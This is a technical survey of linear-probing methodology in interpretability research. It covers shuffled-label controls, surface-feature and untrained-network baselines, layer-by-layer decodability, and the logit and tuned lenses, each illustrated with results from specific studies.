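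The choice between a linear probe and a more flexible one sometimes makes little difference. In one comparison in *Refit the Probe* (2026), a probe with a hidden layer scored 0.969 and the linear probe scored 0.961. On another set of models, the probe with a hidden layer did slightly worse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends the least flexible probe that works, unless the researcher can justify a more flexible one. It also cites a finding that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to an algorithm of one's choice, in which case the probe is doing all the computation.

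### Shuffled labels

Barez and colleagues list control-task baselines among the standards for probing research, but recent studies mean different things by a control. The control in *Refit the Probe* keeps each sequence's labels together and shuffles them between sequences. On a task that tracks parity (whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even), real probes scored almost 1.0 and control probes scored between 0.498 and 0.502. The lowest real-probe score for a transformer was 0.938, on a task that tracks successive reorderings of three objects. Control probes scored about 0.18 on that task.

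Shuffling the labels can reveal a leak between training and test data, but it can't measure how much a probe is able to construct. A shuffled label has no connection with its sequence, so if the test sequences are new, memorising cannot help and even an enormous probe would score at the baseline. Assigning each word a random tag is a better test of capacity, since a probe can learn the tags and apply them to new sentences.

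In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) designed a shuffle to target one particular shortcut. They recorded hidden states while a model wrote out its reasoning, then inserted each state into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. If the model answered correctly, they labelled the state "recovering". Linear probes predicted this label for new questions with an average AUROC of 0.836 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.796 on Qwen 2.5 7B, over 25 tasks.

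Earlier states recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting how far along the reasoning is. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore shuffled the real labels among the states at the same position, which keeps the success rate at each position but breaks every other connection between states and labels. The control probes reached AUROCs of only 0.552 and 0.532, so position explains little of the result. The selectivities were 0.284 and 0.263, but these are differences in AUROC and are not comparable with Hewitt and Liang's percentage points.

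Selectivity was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model, but this is less impressive for the weakest, Qwen on judging causes. Its probe had an AUROC of 0.524 and a selectivity of 0.042, so the control probe must have scored 0.482, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The difference between the two probes probably reflects noise in the control.

The probe could still take a different shortcut by recognising which questions are easy. The shuffle mixes labels from different questions, so it also removes any information in the labels about question difficulty. A probe that used this shortcut would beat the control without distinguishing the states within a single chain of reasoning. Shuffling labels only among the states of each question would test for this.

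### Surface features

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, argue that control tasks do not fit their experiment. For each letter, they trained a linear probe to predict how often the letter occurs in a word. No word appeared in both the training and the test data, so a probe could not rely on memorised counts. They add that a token's identity does not reveal its spelling, and that a linear probe without a bias has little capacity to memorise.

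Datta and colleagues are right that random labels would be uninformative here, since every probe would fail on new words. But a probe can construct a count in other ways. In their whole-word test, the test words are new, but the tokens in them may have appeared in training. If a model splits "kindness" and "darkness" so that both end in the token "ness", a probe can learn from one word that this token adds two s's and apply that to the other. A word's count is the sum of its tokens' counts, and a linear readout can compute a sum. Their separate test on single tokens rules this out, because the test tokens are also new. Word length is another clue, since longer words tend to contain more of any letter. A classifier that received only the length and the last few letters would show how well such clues predict the count.

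Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, makes a comparison of this kind compulsory. The aim there is to find out whether a model's training data included the questions of a benchmark. A probe tries to distinguish the suspect questions from similar ones that the model has not seen. It may succeed merely because the two sets differ in topic or style, so Braun requires a random-label task and also the strongest classifier that one can build from surface features. These include average token embeddings, short strings of characters, length and punctuation, and how predictable the text is to an unrelated model. The obvious measure is then

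excess = probe accuracy − surface classifier's accuracy

Braun tested this measure on simulated data without any contamination, where a sound test should raise a false alarm about 5% of the time. The rate was 3% with 96 surface features, 53% with 400 and 99% with 1,200. With more features, the surface classifier had more weights to estimate from a limited number of examples, so its accuracy fell from 65.2% to 57.0% and the probe looked better by comparison. The same thing can happen whenever a researcher subtracts one classifier's score from another's and one is harder to fit than the other.

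Braun's remedy is to compare layers with each other, so that the surface classifier's score cancels out, and to correct for how surface differences vary with depth. This worked in simulations, but on real models the correction was less certain than the result it was meant to correct. Including that uncertainty raised the only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745, and Braun draws no conclusion about contamination from that result.

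### A perfect score on reasoning types

Subtraction cannot help when the surface difference and the label coincide completely. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one each for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (choosing the best explanation). A linear probe at layer 32 of Qwen3-14B's 40 layers identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy on held-out questions.

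The deductive questions all came from one dataset, and each of the other two types came from its own, so the probe may only have recognised the dataset. To check, Sahoo and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the hidden states from the dataset's name, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted its predictions from the hidden states and trained the probe again on what was left. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They conclude that the separation came entirely from the format of the tasks.

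The conclusion doesn't follow, because the dataset's name and the reasoning type are the same label here, so the regression removes the label being probed for. Suppose the network had computed the type and held it in one unit, with a value of 1 for deductive questions and 0 for the rest. The dataset's name would predict that unit perfectly, so the subtraction would erase it and the probe would still drop to chance accuracy. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may remove genuine signal. They leave to future work a milder version that removes only the number of options and the response length.

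Their other checks do not settle the matter either. The abductive questions have two answer options and the others have four, so a classifier given only the number of options should identify every abductive question and reach about 67% accuracy. They report 33.3% for this classifier, which suggests that it did not fit properly. When they left out the abductive questions, the probe still separated the other two types almost perfectly, so the number of options cannot be the whole explanation. Differences in topic and vocabulary between science questions and logic puzzles could easily account for the rest, but so could a difference in reasoning. Distinguishing these explanations would require questions of different reasoning types from a single dataset, with the same format and similar vocabulary.

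## Do probes also succeed on untrained networks?

A transformer with random initial weights and a trained linear probe is close to a reservoir computer. The main difference is that attention, not a recurrent loop, brings in the earlier input. If a probe does as well on this untrained transformer as on the trained one, training the network was not needed for the score. Control tasks cannot show this, because they change the labels and leave the network as it is.

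### Chemical properties in a random network

A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026) made this comparison in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* for SynFlowNet, a transformer that designs molecules step by step from purchasable ingredients and known reactions. Its training rewarded molecules with high drug-likeness, a score that combines several chemical properties. The researchers recorded a hidden state of 256 numbers for each of 32,054 molecules and trained linear probes to predict eleven properties from these states.

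The probes predicted molecule size with an R² of 0.996, the presence of a halogen such as chlorine with an AUROC of 1.000, and drug-likeness with an R² of 0.586. Probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance.

A S and colleagues then ran the same molecules through a network with the same architecture but random weights. For every property, the probe's score was within 0.036 of its score on the trained network. For drug-likeness, the probe scored 0.581 on the untrained network, and training added only 0.005, even though drug-likeness was the property the training rewarded. For size and weight, the probe scored slightly higher on the untrained network.

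Probes can succeed on this untrained network because it receives the atoms and bonds as input and pools its results over all the atoms. Molecular weight is the sum of the atoms' weights, and the usual formulas for polarity and for solubility in fat also add up contributions from atoms and small groups. Random layers that mix each atom's features with those of its neighbours can supply many such contributions, and a linear readout can weight them. Even without a network, a linear readout given only simple counts and a standard list of molecular fragments predicted drug-likeness with an R² of 0.612.

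In a harder test, the probes had to predict the properties of molecules whose core structures were absent from their training data. The readout without a network fell to 0.568 for drug-likeness, while the probe on the trained network hardly changed and was now ahead by 0.019. Having tested an untrained copy of the network, A S and colleagues do not take this lead as a sign of learned chemistry, but they have not yet run that copy on the harder test.

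### Dependencies between tool calls

Probes did much worse on the untrained network in a study of language-model agents. In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) had Qwen3-32B act as a customer-service agent for a simulated shop. The agent calls software tools, and one call often supplies something a later call needs. For example, it may look up a customer and then use the customer's number to find an order.

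The probe was trained to predict whether a call used something from an earlier call's output. Its input was the hidden states at the ends of the two calls, each averaged over seven layers. The data consisted of 1,129 pairs of calls from 105 conversations, and Sun and Kazakov tested each conversation with a probe trained on the others.

Agents in this shop tend to follow the same routine, so the order of the calls is enough to predict much of the answer. Sun and Kazakov therefore used conditional probing, with a baseline of five numbers: the positions of the two calls, the distance between them, the total number of calls, and the later call's position divided by that total.

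| The probe receives | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position only | 0.792 |
| Untrained states | 0.755 |
| Untrained states and position | 0.738 |
| Trained states | 0.869 |
| Trained states and position | 0.869 |
| Position, tool names and text overlap | 0.830 |

The trained states score 0.869, about 0.08 above the 0.792 for position alone, and the untrained states score 0.738, which is 0.053 below it. Sun and Kazakov attribute the whole 0.131 difference between trained and untrained states to training. That is probably too much, because the drop below 0.792 only reflects the difficulty of fitting 10,240 extra weights to about 1,100 examples. The gain of 0.08 over position is a safer estimate, and the trained states beat the tool names and text overlap by only 0.039.

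A stricter definition of a dependency strengthens the case for the trained states. When Sun and Kazakov counted only identifiers that one call returned and a later call used as an identifier, position alone dropped to 0.658, while the trained states scored 0.947. They did not report a score for the untrained states on these labels.

The two studies differ partly in what the probes had to find. Many chemical properties are close to sums over the parts of a molecule, while detecting a dependency between calls requires matching two pieces of text that may be far apart. Attention in an untrained transformer does not favour matching text and spreads almost evenly over the earlier tokens. The resulting average can still indicate roughly how far along the conversation is, which may be why the untrained states scored 0.755 by themselves. The untrained token embeddings alone, before any attention,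 scored 0.533.

The molecule probes also had about 100 training examples per weight, while the tool-call probes had only about one example for every nine weights. With enough examples, a probe might still extract a quantity that is hard to extract from random states, so the small sample may partly explain the failure in the second study.

### Random encoders for sentences

The effect of sample size was already clear in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018). Zhang and Bowman compared trained LSTMs with LSTMs left at their random initial weights, and explicitly linked the untrained ones to reservoir computing. Their probes had a hidden layer of 1,000 units, so they were more flexible than linear probes. The table gives part-of-speech accuracy for probes trained on all the labelled sentences or on a fraction of them. The last column is the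 accuracy of always choosing a word's most frequent tag.

| Labelled data | Best trained model | Untrained LSTM | Most frequent tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 89.9% |
| 10% | 96.1% | 90.6% | 88.6% |
| 1% | 94.8% | 74.5% | 81.8% |

When the probe is trained on all the labels, the untrained network scores only about three points below the trained one. With 1% of the labels, the gap grows to 20 points, and the untrained network does worse than a lookup table from words to tags. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe recognised the neighbouring words in the untrained network's state and memorised the tag for each combination, which takes many examples.

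To check, they trained probes to identify the neighbouring words. The untrained LSTMs did better at this than every trained one. So the trained models' advantage in tagging cannot come from making the neighbouring words easier to decode. Training must have made the states represent grammatical categories more directly.

A random network can also do well because it receives good inputs. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) fed pretrained word vectors into random networks, including an echo state network, to produce sentence vectors, and trained only a linear classifier on these. On ten tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive, the trained encoder InferSent beat the best random encoder by an average of 1.7 points. SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train, was 0.4 points behind the best random encoder, though its older word vectors put it at a disadvantage.

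Part of the random encoders' success came from their width. A plain average of the word vectors, which has 300 numbers, correctly classified 81.5% of questions by type. Randomly projecting each word vector to 4,096 numbers before combining the vectors raised accuracy to 88.8%. Wieting and Kiela therefore recommend comparing a trained encoder with a random one of equal width.

Training mattered more for word order. When the task was to detect whether two adjacent words had been swapped, the random projection did no better than guessing because it discards word order. SkipThought got 69.4% right, the echo state network 62.9% and InferSent 57.3%, so a random recurrent network preserved this information better than one of the trained encoders. The random projection did better than SkipThought at naming a word that occurs in the sentence, with 97.1% against 79.9%.

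### Random layers with trained embeddings

Some experiments with random transformers seem to show much greater abilities, but they train more than a readout. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), Zhong and Andreas froze the two random layers of a transformer and trained the token and position embeddings as well as the output matrix. They also tried training the output matrix alone, which is the reservoir design. These are the typical accuracies on new examples at a width of 1,024.

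| Task | Everything trained | Embeddings and output trained | Only output trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100% | 100% | 0.4% |
| Finding the value that follows a marker | 100% | 100% | 17.7% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 100% | 100% | 27.3% |
| Checking whether parentheses balance | 92.3% | 100% | 92.3% |

Training the embeddings and leaving the output matrix random was enough for a perfect score on every task except modular addition. Much of the success therefore comes from the choice of input.

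Modular addition shows how this can work. The transformer has to give the remainder of a + b after division by 199. Suppose training places each number a on a circle, at the point (cos θa, sin θa), with θ = 2π/199. The position of the sum on the circle is then

cos θ(a+b) = cos θa · cos θb − sin θa · sin θb

sin θ(a+b) = sin θa · cos θb + cos θa · sin θb

The frozen layers only have to supply products of the coordinates, which generic nonlinear features can approximate. The readout can give each possible answer c the score

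cos θc · cos θ(a+b) + sin θc · sin θ(a+b) = cos θ(a+b−c)

For each c, this is a weighted sum of the two coordinates of a + b, and it is largest when c is the right answer. Zhong and Andreas found circles in the trained embeddings, and two further measurements also fit such a method.

In this solution, the embeddings encode that 3 comes between 2 and 4. If they stay random, the numbers are represented by 199 unrelated vectors. Training only the output matrix then gave 47.9% accuracy on the training pairs and 0.4% on new ones, slightly below the 0.5% expected from guessing. The network had memorised almost half of the training sums without learning to add.

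Zhong and Andreas conclude that some algorithmic abilities are present in transformers before training. The frozen layers contain operations that suit these tasks, but training had to find an encoding of the inputs that uses those operations. A linear probe cannot find such an encoding because it does not affect what enters the network.

Trained embeddings do not fully make up for random layers. At a width of 16, the random transformer solved 1.3% of the modular sums, compared with 97.2% for a fully trained one. A fully trained transformer of width 128 memorised about 81% of a list of arbitrary associations, and one with random layers memorised about 5%. On simple children's stories, the loss was 2.64 for random layers of width 512, equivalent to choosing among 14 equally likely tokens, and 1.35 for the fully trained models, equivalent to choosing among four. A fully trained model of width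 32 did about as well as the random one, with roughly a fourteenth of the trained parameters.

### Frozen pretrained transformers

Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, compared random layers with layers pretrained on text, using tasks unrelated to language. They froze GPT-2's attention and feedforward parts and trained a new input layer, a new output layer and the position embeddings. They also trained the scales and offsets of the layer normalisation, which rescales the hidden state inside each layer. In the last column below, the layers are random and only the output layer is trained.

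| Task | Pretrained layers | Random layers | Random layers, only output trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring a half-hidden bit string | 100% | 75.8% | 75% |
| XOR of two bit strings | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Nested list operations | 38.4% | 34.3% | 17% |
| Handwritten digits | 98.0% | 91.7% | 25% |
| Small photographs | 68.2% | 61.7% | 20% |

Some of the scores for random layers are less impressive when compared with simple baselines. In the first task, half of the bits are visible, so guessing the rest would give 75%. For handwritten digits, Lu and colleagues note that a linear classifier on the raw pixels gets about 92%, so the random transformer with its trained input layer did no better than a readout alone.

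A transformer with only its output layer trained did far worse than a readout applied directly to the image. The image entered as 64 patches, and the output layer received only the state at the last patch, so it relied on random attention to carry information from the others. An untrained transformer can therefore be a weaker baseline than the input itself.

XOR shows most clearly what the extra training can do. Training only the readout left accuracy at chance, but also training the scales and offsets of the layer normalisation raised it to 100%. These make up about 37,000 of the network's more than 100 million parameters, but they act inside the network, where they can change the inputs to each nonlinearity.

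The figures for training only the output are not very reliable. Lu and colleagues report 15% for the pretrained layers on list operations in one experiment and about 33% in others, apparently because they fitted the readout differently. The 25% on digits might also be higher with a better-fitted readout.

### What the gap between trained and untrained means

The difference between a probe's scores on the trained and untrained networks measures how much more accessible training made the quantity to that probe, given the number of examples used to fit it.

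Training can improve a network even when the gap in probe accuracy is small. The trained SynFlowNet designs molecules with high drug-likeness and the untrained one cannot, yet probes scored about the same on both. The probes tested properties that were easy to read from the input, whereas the network's task is to choose the next reaction. A probe for that choice might well have shown a large gap. Training also could not raise the scores for some properties, such as the presence of halogens, which probes detected perfectly in both networks.

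The size of the gap between trained and untrained networks depends on the measure too. In Zhang and Bowman's experiment with all the labels, training improved tagging by only about three points but halved the errors. The gap can also be negative. Training made the identities of neighbouring words less accessible to the probe, presumably because keeping them in that form didn't help the networks with the task they were trained on.

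A large gap in probe scores between trained and untrained networks is good evidence that training made the quantity more accessible, provided that both probes had a fair chance to fit. It does not show that the network uses the quantity. Sun and Kazakov found a large gap and tested whether the agent used the information by copying the hidden state at an earlier call from one conversation into another. At layer 57 of 64, this moved the probe's reading at a later call slightly towards the first conversation, by about 0.008, but the agent's next tool call did not change in any of the 80 pairs of conversations. The agent may still use the information, because the original text was still there and it could have found the dependency again from other tokens.

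### Are random initial weights a fair baseline?

A network's random initial weights are the natural comparison for finding what training changed. They are less suitable for testing whether any generic set of features would have been enough. Reservoir engineers adjust the scale of a random network's weights and the strength of its inputs, and these choices can decide whether it works at all. In Wieting and Kiela's experiments, echo state networks were generally the best random encoders, and they think this was mainly because these networks had more settings to tune.

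Lu and colleagues tested how much the scale of the random weights matters by drawing them with the same mean and standard deviation in each layer as the pretrained ones. On handwritten digits, accuracy rose from 91.7% to 97.2%, which reduced the advantage of pretraining from 6.3 points to 0.8. On the bit strings, it rose from 75.8% to 100%, but on photographs it fell from 61.7% to 56.5%. Comparing against the default random weights can therefore overstate or understate the importance of training, depending on the task. These experiments also trained the input layer, so the effect on a plain probe could differ.

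Sun and Kazakov's untrained copy had random token embeddings as well as random layers, so the gap between it and the trained network reflects the training of both. Wieting and Kiela kept the trained word vectors and randomised only what came after them. Doing the same in a transformer would show how much the trained layers contribute beyond the trained embeddings.

A single random copy may also be unrepresentative. A S and colleagues used only one, and they acknowledge that the spread they report comes from different data splits, not different initial weights. Zhang and Bowman's two untrained LSTMs differed by only about 0.1 points in their best tagging scores with all the labels, which suggests this is a minor problem for networks of reasonable width. The choice of copy matters more when the claimed effect of training is very small.

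A random layer inside a trained network differs from a layer in an untrained one because the layers around it have been trained. Coil and Cheney, in *What Makes Freezing Layers in Deep Neural Networks Effective?* (2025), trained small image classifiers in which every third layer stayed random. Linear classifiers often separated the image classes better using the hidden states of these networks than using those of fully trained ones. At the largest width, the networks with random layers also classified more new photographs correctly (46.4% against 43.6%).

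Cover's theorem gives reason to expect better separation when a random layer is wider than the layer before it. Coil and Cheney found that separation could improve even when the random layer was narrower, and they suggest that the trained layers had adapted to use the random layer. A probe's score can therefore rise at a layer whose weights never changed, because training has changed the layer's input.

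## Can probing layer by layer show where a quantity is computed?

To find out where a network computes something, researchers usually train one probe per layer and plot the probes' accuracy against depth. They infer that the computation happens at the layer where the curve rises. Alain and Bengio plotted such curves for image classifiers and found that the classes became easier to separate with depth.

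In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) gave language models small problems such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?, and trained a separate probe for every layer, token position and variable. They write that a very accurate probe suggests the answer is "already computed" at that layer and position. Before Qwen2.5-7B began to write out its reasoning, no probe exceeded 17.9% accuracy for A or 50.5% for B. Once it was writing, probe accuracy was almost perfect for both. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) likewise treats accuracy near 100% as a guide to the critical layers. But accuracy can rise for several reasons, and only some of them are computations in the ordinary sense.

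### What can make the curve rise?

A layer may have computed the quantity itself. The two-ReLU layer computed the product of its inputs, and a linear probe's R² for that product rose from 0 before the layer to 1 after it.

Attention may also have moved information from one position to another. Suppose a position holds a random digit a, and the next layer copies in a second digit b from elsewhere. A linear probe can then add them by itself. If it gives each possible sum s the score

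s(a + b) − s²/2

the correct sum always scores highest. The probe's accuracy jumps from 10% to 100% at a layer that has added nothing. (Kudo and colleagues' problems mix addition and subtraction. That blocks this exact shortcut, because the readout would have to multiply the second digit by +1 or −1 depending on the operation.)

Sometimes a ridge probe's R² rises from one layer to the next only because the activity encoding the quantity gets larger. Suppose the quantity lies along one direction, and the summed squared activity along it equals the ridge penalty λ. The penalty then halves the fitted values, and R² is 0.75. If the next layer multiplies that activity by ten, R² rises to 0.9999. Standardising each unit before fitting removes this effect if one unit encodes only the quantity, but not if the quantity accounts for a small part of the activity in each of many units.

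A layer may also move the quantity into a direction that is easier to read. If two units hold s + 0.01q and s − 0.01q, a readout can recover q with weights of 50 and −50, but regularisation penalises such large weights. A layer that does the subtraction and writes q into a separate unit makes q much easier to probe, even though it has only computed a weighted sum.

With unlimited data and no penalty, a linear probe would not benefit from a change of size or direction, because it could already compute any weighted sum of the same numbers. Its score could rise only through a nonlinearity or information from another position. Real probes have limited data and usually a penalty, so it is worth checking whether the rise stays at the same layer when the penalty or the number of examples changes.

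The layer where the curve peaks is no more reliable as a guide to where the quantity is computed. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) points out that two classes can be furthest apart at a layer where the direction separating them is still rotating from layer to layer. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) marks a stretch of layers around each peak instead of a single layer. A concept has 2.2 stretches on average, and for causation in GPT-2 XL, one stretch covers all 48 layers. The paper treats where the causal work happens as a separate question.

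### Why probe the input embedding?

Probe accuracy that is high at every layer may only show that the answer was easy to read from the input. In *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, Leung (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to tell positive from negative adjectives. The probe at layer 0, which reads the embedding before any attention or feedforward part has run, classified all 48 test prompts correctly, even though their adjectives did not occur in the training prompts. Positive adjectives have similar embeddings, so the probe could generalise from one to another without any computation by the layers.

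Leung then changed the label so that it also depended on negation. "Wonderful" and "not terrible" counted as positive, "terrible" and "not wonderful" as negative. This label is an XOR of the adjective and the negation, so neither alone predicts it. On 64 test prompts, accuracy was exactly 50% at layer 0, 73% at layer 4, 88% at layer 5 and 100% by layer 8. Accuracy at layers 1 to 3 was between 56% and 64%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with so few prompts.

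The second curve shows that the layers did something a linear readout of the embeddings could not do, but they may not have learned to do it in training. Generic nonlinear units can supply products, so the curve might also have risen above 50% for an untrained copy of the model, which Leung did not test. Leung does stress that a rising curve shows where a concept becomes readable, which may not be where the model builds it.

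Many tasks fall between these extremes. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) uses linear probes to sort prompts into six levels of cognitive complexity. Some words are clues to the level, so even at the earliest layers the probes' accuracy was well above the 16.7% expected from guessing. Only the rise in accuracy after those layers can be evidence about the later layers.

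The layer-0 check can fail if the probe reads a single position, because at layer 0 that position holds only its own token. If every prompt ends in a question mark, the last embedding is always the same and a probe on it can do no better than chance. Accuracy may then jump at the first attention layer merely because attention has brought in information from other tokens. A fairer baseline is a probe on all the input embeddings, either averaged or concatenated. Leung's probes read the average over all positions, so they don't have this problem.

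### Following a permutation step by step

Depth profiles are easier to interpret when the intermediate steps have known answers. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) uses a ring of 16 numbered nodes. The prompt lists the ring's links in shuffled order, then gives a start node and a number of hops. If the links include 3→11, 11→6, 6→2 and 2→9, four hops from node 3 lead to node 9. The answers in the training text never included the intermediate nodes, so the model had to find them unaided.

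They compared two kinds of small transformer that both apply 32 layers. The looped kind runs one block of four layers eight times, feeding each output back in. The ordinary kind has 32 separate layers and eight times as many parameters. For every layer and every hop, they trained a linear probe to predict the node reached from the hidden state just before the answer. The test prompts contained new rings. The table gives the first layer at which a probe's selectivity reached 0.5 on four-hop questions, for three training runs of each kind.

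| Model | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, run 1 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Looped, run 2 | 8 | 13 | 20 | 24 |
| Looped, run 3 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Ordinary, run 1 | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Ordinary, run 2 | 17 | 25 | 29 | 30 |
| Ordinary, run 3 | 25 | 28 | 32 | 31 |

In the looped models, the nodes become decodable in the order of the walk, roughly one per pass through the block. In the ordinary models, nearly all of them become decodable in the last eight layers.

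The looped result is much better evidence than a single rising curve. A change in activity size could make one label easier to decode at some layer, but it would be unlikely to make different nodes decodable in the right order. In an untrained looped model, the same probes stayed within 0.8 percentage points of chance. The timing also depended on how many passes the model had. On eight-hop questions, models with 16 passes through a two-layer block mostly took about one hop per pass, while models with four passes through an eight-layer block completed several hops in one pass.

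Sesodia and colleagues also tested whether a looped model took the shorter route backward, since twelve hops forward around a ring of 16 nodes end at the same node as four hops backward. The probes for all twelve forward nodes reached a selectivity of at least 0.92, while those for the three nodes on the backward route peaked at 0.29.

But the method has a limit. In the model in the last row of the table, the third node became decodable at layer 32, one layer after the answer. Either the model represented the node earlier in another form or at another position, or it found the answer without using that node. One looped model with 16 passes answered 99% of the eight-hop questions correctly, although hops 2 to 7 never became decodable.

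The first 25 layers of the ordinary models are ambiguous for the same reason. The models could be using those layers to work out, at the position of each link, where two or four hops from that link would lead, and a probe that reads only the position before the answer would miss this. A looped model uses the same four layers in every pass, so its profile shows when a step happens but not which weights are responsible for it.

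### Parsing a formal grammar

In *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models*, Parley used an artificial grammar for which the best possible prediction can be calculated. Each sentence starts as one symbol. In each of three rounds, every symbol splits into two or three others according to fixed rules. The symbols after the last round are the tokens, and the transformer has to predict the last token from the others. Short stretches of tokens can often be grouped in more than one way, so good predictions require information about the whole tree of splits.

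The inside-outside algorithm solves this problem optimally. Its inside pass works upwards from the tokens, calculating the probability that each hidden symbol would produce each stretch of the sentence. The outside pass then works downwards, uses the rest of the sentence to discount groupings that do not fit, and calculates a probability for each possible final token. If a transformer does something similar, the hidden symbols should become decodable before the prediction improves.

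Parley found this order when probing 6-layer and 12-layer transformers from the embedding upwards. Probes for the most abstract of three hidden symbols stopped improving at about the middle layer, while probes for the final token kept improving through the second half of the network.

Because the grammar is known, Parley's formulas give an estimate of how uncertain a model should be if it knows only some of the rules. A model that uses only the two preceding tokens and cannot tell how to group them should be about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.4 equally likely tokens. Correct grouping reduces this to 2, two levels of rules to about 1.4, and all three levels to 1.3. During training, the loss fell in steps to values close to these predictions, and the hidden symbol that the model needed for each step had become decodable by then.

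Parley also trained a three-layer transformer on sentences whose trees all had the same shape, so the model had no grouping to work out. This model had no separate second phase. A probe on its first layer reached the first predicted loss level, a probe on the second layer reached the second, and a probe on the third reached the third. The split into two halves therefore seems to come from what the task requires, not from how transformers work in general.

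The evidence for the order of the two passes is stronger than the evidence for their details. The probes recovered the true hidden symbols, not the probabilities that the inside pass calculates, so a different parser that found the tree before predicting would give similar curves. The probes for hidden symbols also read earlier positions than the probes for the final token, so some of the improvement in the second half may come from attention carrying finished symbols to the last position. Single layers do not correspond to fixed steps of the algorithm, since the changeover comes near layer 3 in the smaller network and near layer 6 in the larger one. Parley did not alter the networks' internal activity to test the account.

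### The output matrix as a second readout

The downstream layers read the same hidden state as the probe, and one can use the last of them, the output matrix W_U, at any layer. A blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced this method in 2020 as the logit lens:

z(ℓ) = W_U h(ℓ)

Researchers usually apply the model's final rescaling to h(ℓ) first. The logit lens then gives the scores the model would produce if it stopped at layer ℓ. It involves no training, so it cannot learn to construct an answer.

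Sesodia and colleagues used the output matrix alongside their probes. In one looped model, it gave the fourth node of the walk a probability of 0.53 after the fourth pass, and the seventh node 1.00 after the seventh pass. It never gave more than 0.10 to a node the walk had already left. Linear probes could still decode each of those nodes for about two more passes, so they were reading remnants that the output matrix did not pick up.

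This clear pattern appeared in only one training run for each number of passes. In the other runs, the logit lens showed only the final answer, although in most of those runs probes could decode intermediate nodes. The lens can therefore miss a linearly decodable quantity, because the quantity may not yet have the direction or size that the output matrix requires. An earlier study found little sign of step-by-step computation in Huginn-3.5B, a much larger looped model. Sesodia and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the study relied on such lenses.

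*One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) illustrates how large this mismatch can be. The study tries to save time by having a language model predict from an intermediate layer. When the output matrix was applied directly, only 0.3% to 1.4% of these early predictions were accepted. A correction that included a single scale factor of 10.4 for the whole state raised the acceptance rate to between 35% and 47%, and a full trained translation of the state raised it to 63.8%. Much of the information that seemed to be missing was therefore present in a format the output matrix could not use directly.

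A trained translation of this kind is the basis of the tuned lens, which *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) introduced as a less brittle version of the logit lens:

z(ℓ) = W_U (A_ℓ h(ℓ) + b_ℓ)

The tuned lens has its own A_ℓ and b_ℓ for each layer. Training on ordinary text adjusts them so that the resulting probabilities match the model's final output as closely as possible (*LLM Microscope*, 2025). In tests on models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens was more reliable than the logit lens.

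W_U A_ℓ is a matrix, so the tuned lens is a linear probe whose labels are the model's own predictions. Like any probe, it can compute part of the answer itself. If hidden states that encode France often come before the output "Paris", the translator can learn to map one to the other, even at a layer where the network has not yet computed the capital. Training encourages such shortcuts because it rewards only agreement with the final output. The tuned lens may therefore obscure intermediate steps that the logit lens would show.

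Comparing the logit lens with the tuned lens gives a rough idea of what the later layers contribute. If the tuned lens comes much closer to the final output, a linear translation of the state would have been enough to close that part of the gap, though the later layers may have closed it another way. If even the best possible linear translation falls short of the final output, the later layers must have added a nonlinearity or information from other positions.

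In practice, we never know whether the translator is the best possible. In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, a translator with an added nonlinear branch and three times as many parameters raised the acceptance rate only from 63.8% to 64.5%. Its accuracy on the training data reached 95.4%, so it had evidently memorised a good deal of that data. The remaining gap may reflect work that only the later layers can do, but more training data might also have reduced it.

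### Does linear structure come from linear readers?

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that linear probes succeed because parts of the network itself read linearly, namely the output matrix and the part of attention that copies information between positions. Suppose one of these parts has to extract a feature, for example that a text is about France, from many different contexts. The extracted value is

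w · h

for some fixed vector w. Two contexts with the same value can differ in any direction perpendicular to w, but they must agree along w. The feature therefore has the same direction in every context, and a linear probe can find it.

This is correct, but the theorem applies only to features that a linear readout can already recover in every context. It describes the form of those features but doesn't determine which quantities will be among them. It also doesn't cover everything the network can use, since feedforward parts can use quantities that a linear probe misses. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge a similar exception for features that help determine the attention weights.

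Their experiment is more informative than the theorem. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of the output matrix. This nonlinear readout was right about 95% of the time, while a linear probe on the same hidden states was right about 20% of the time. In some training runs, the embeddings formed a circle, as they did in Zhong and Andreas's modular addition, and the linear probe succeeded too.

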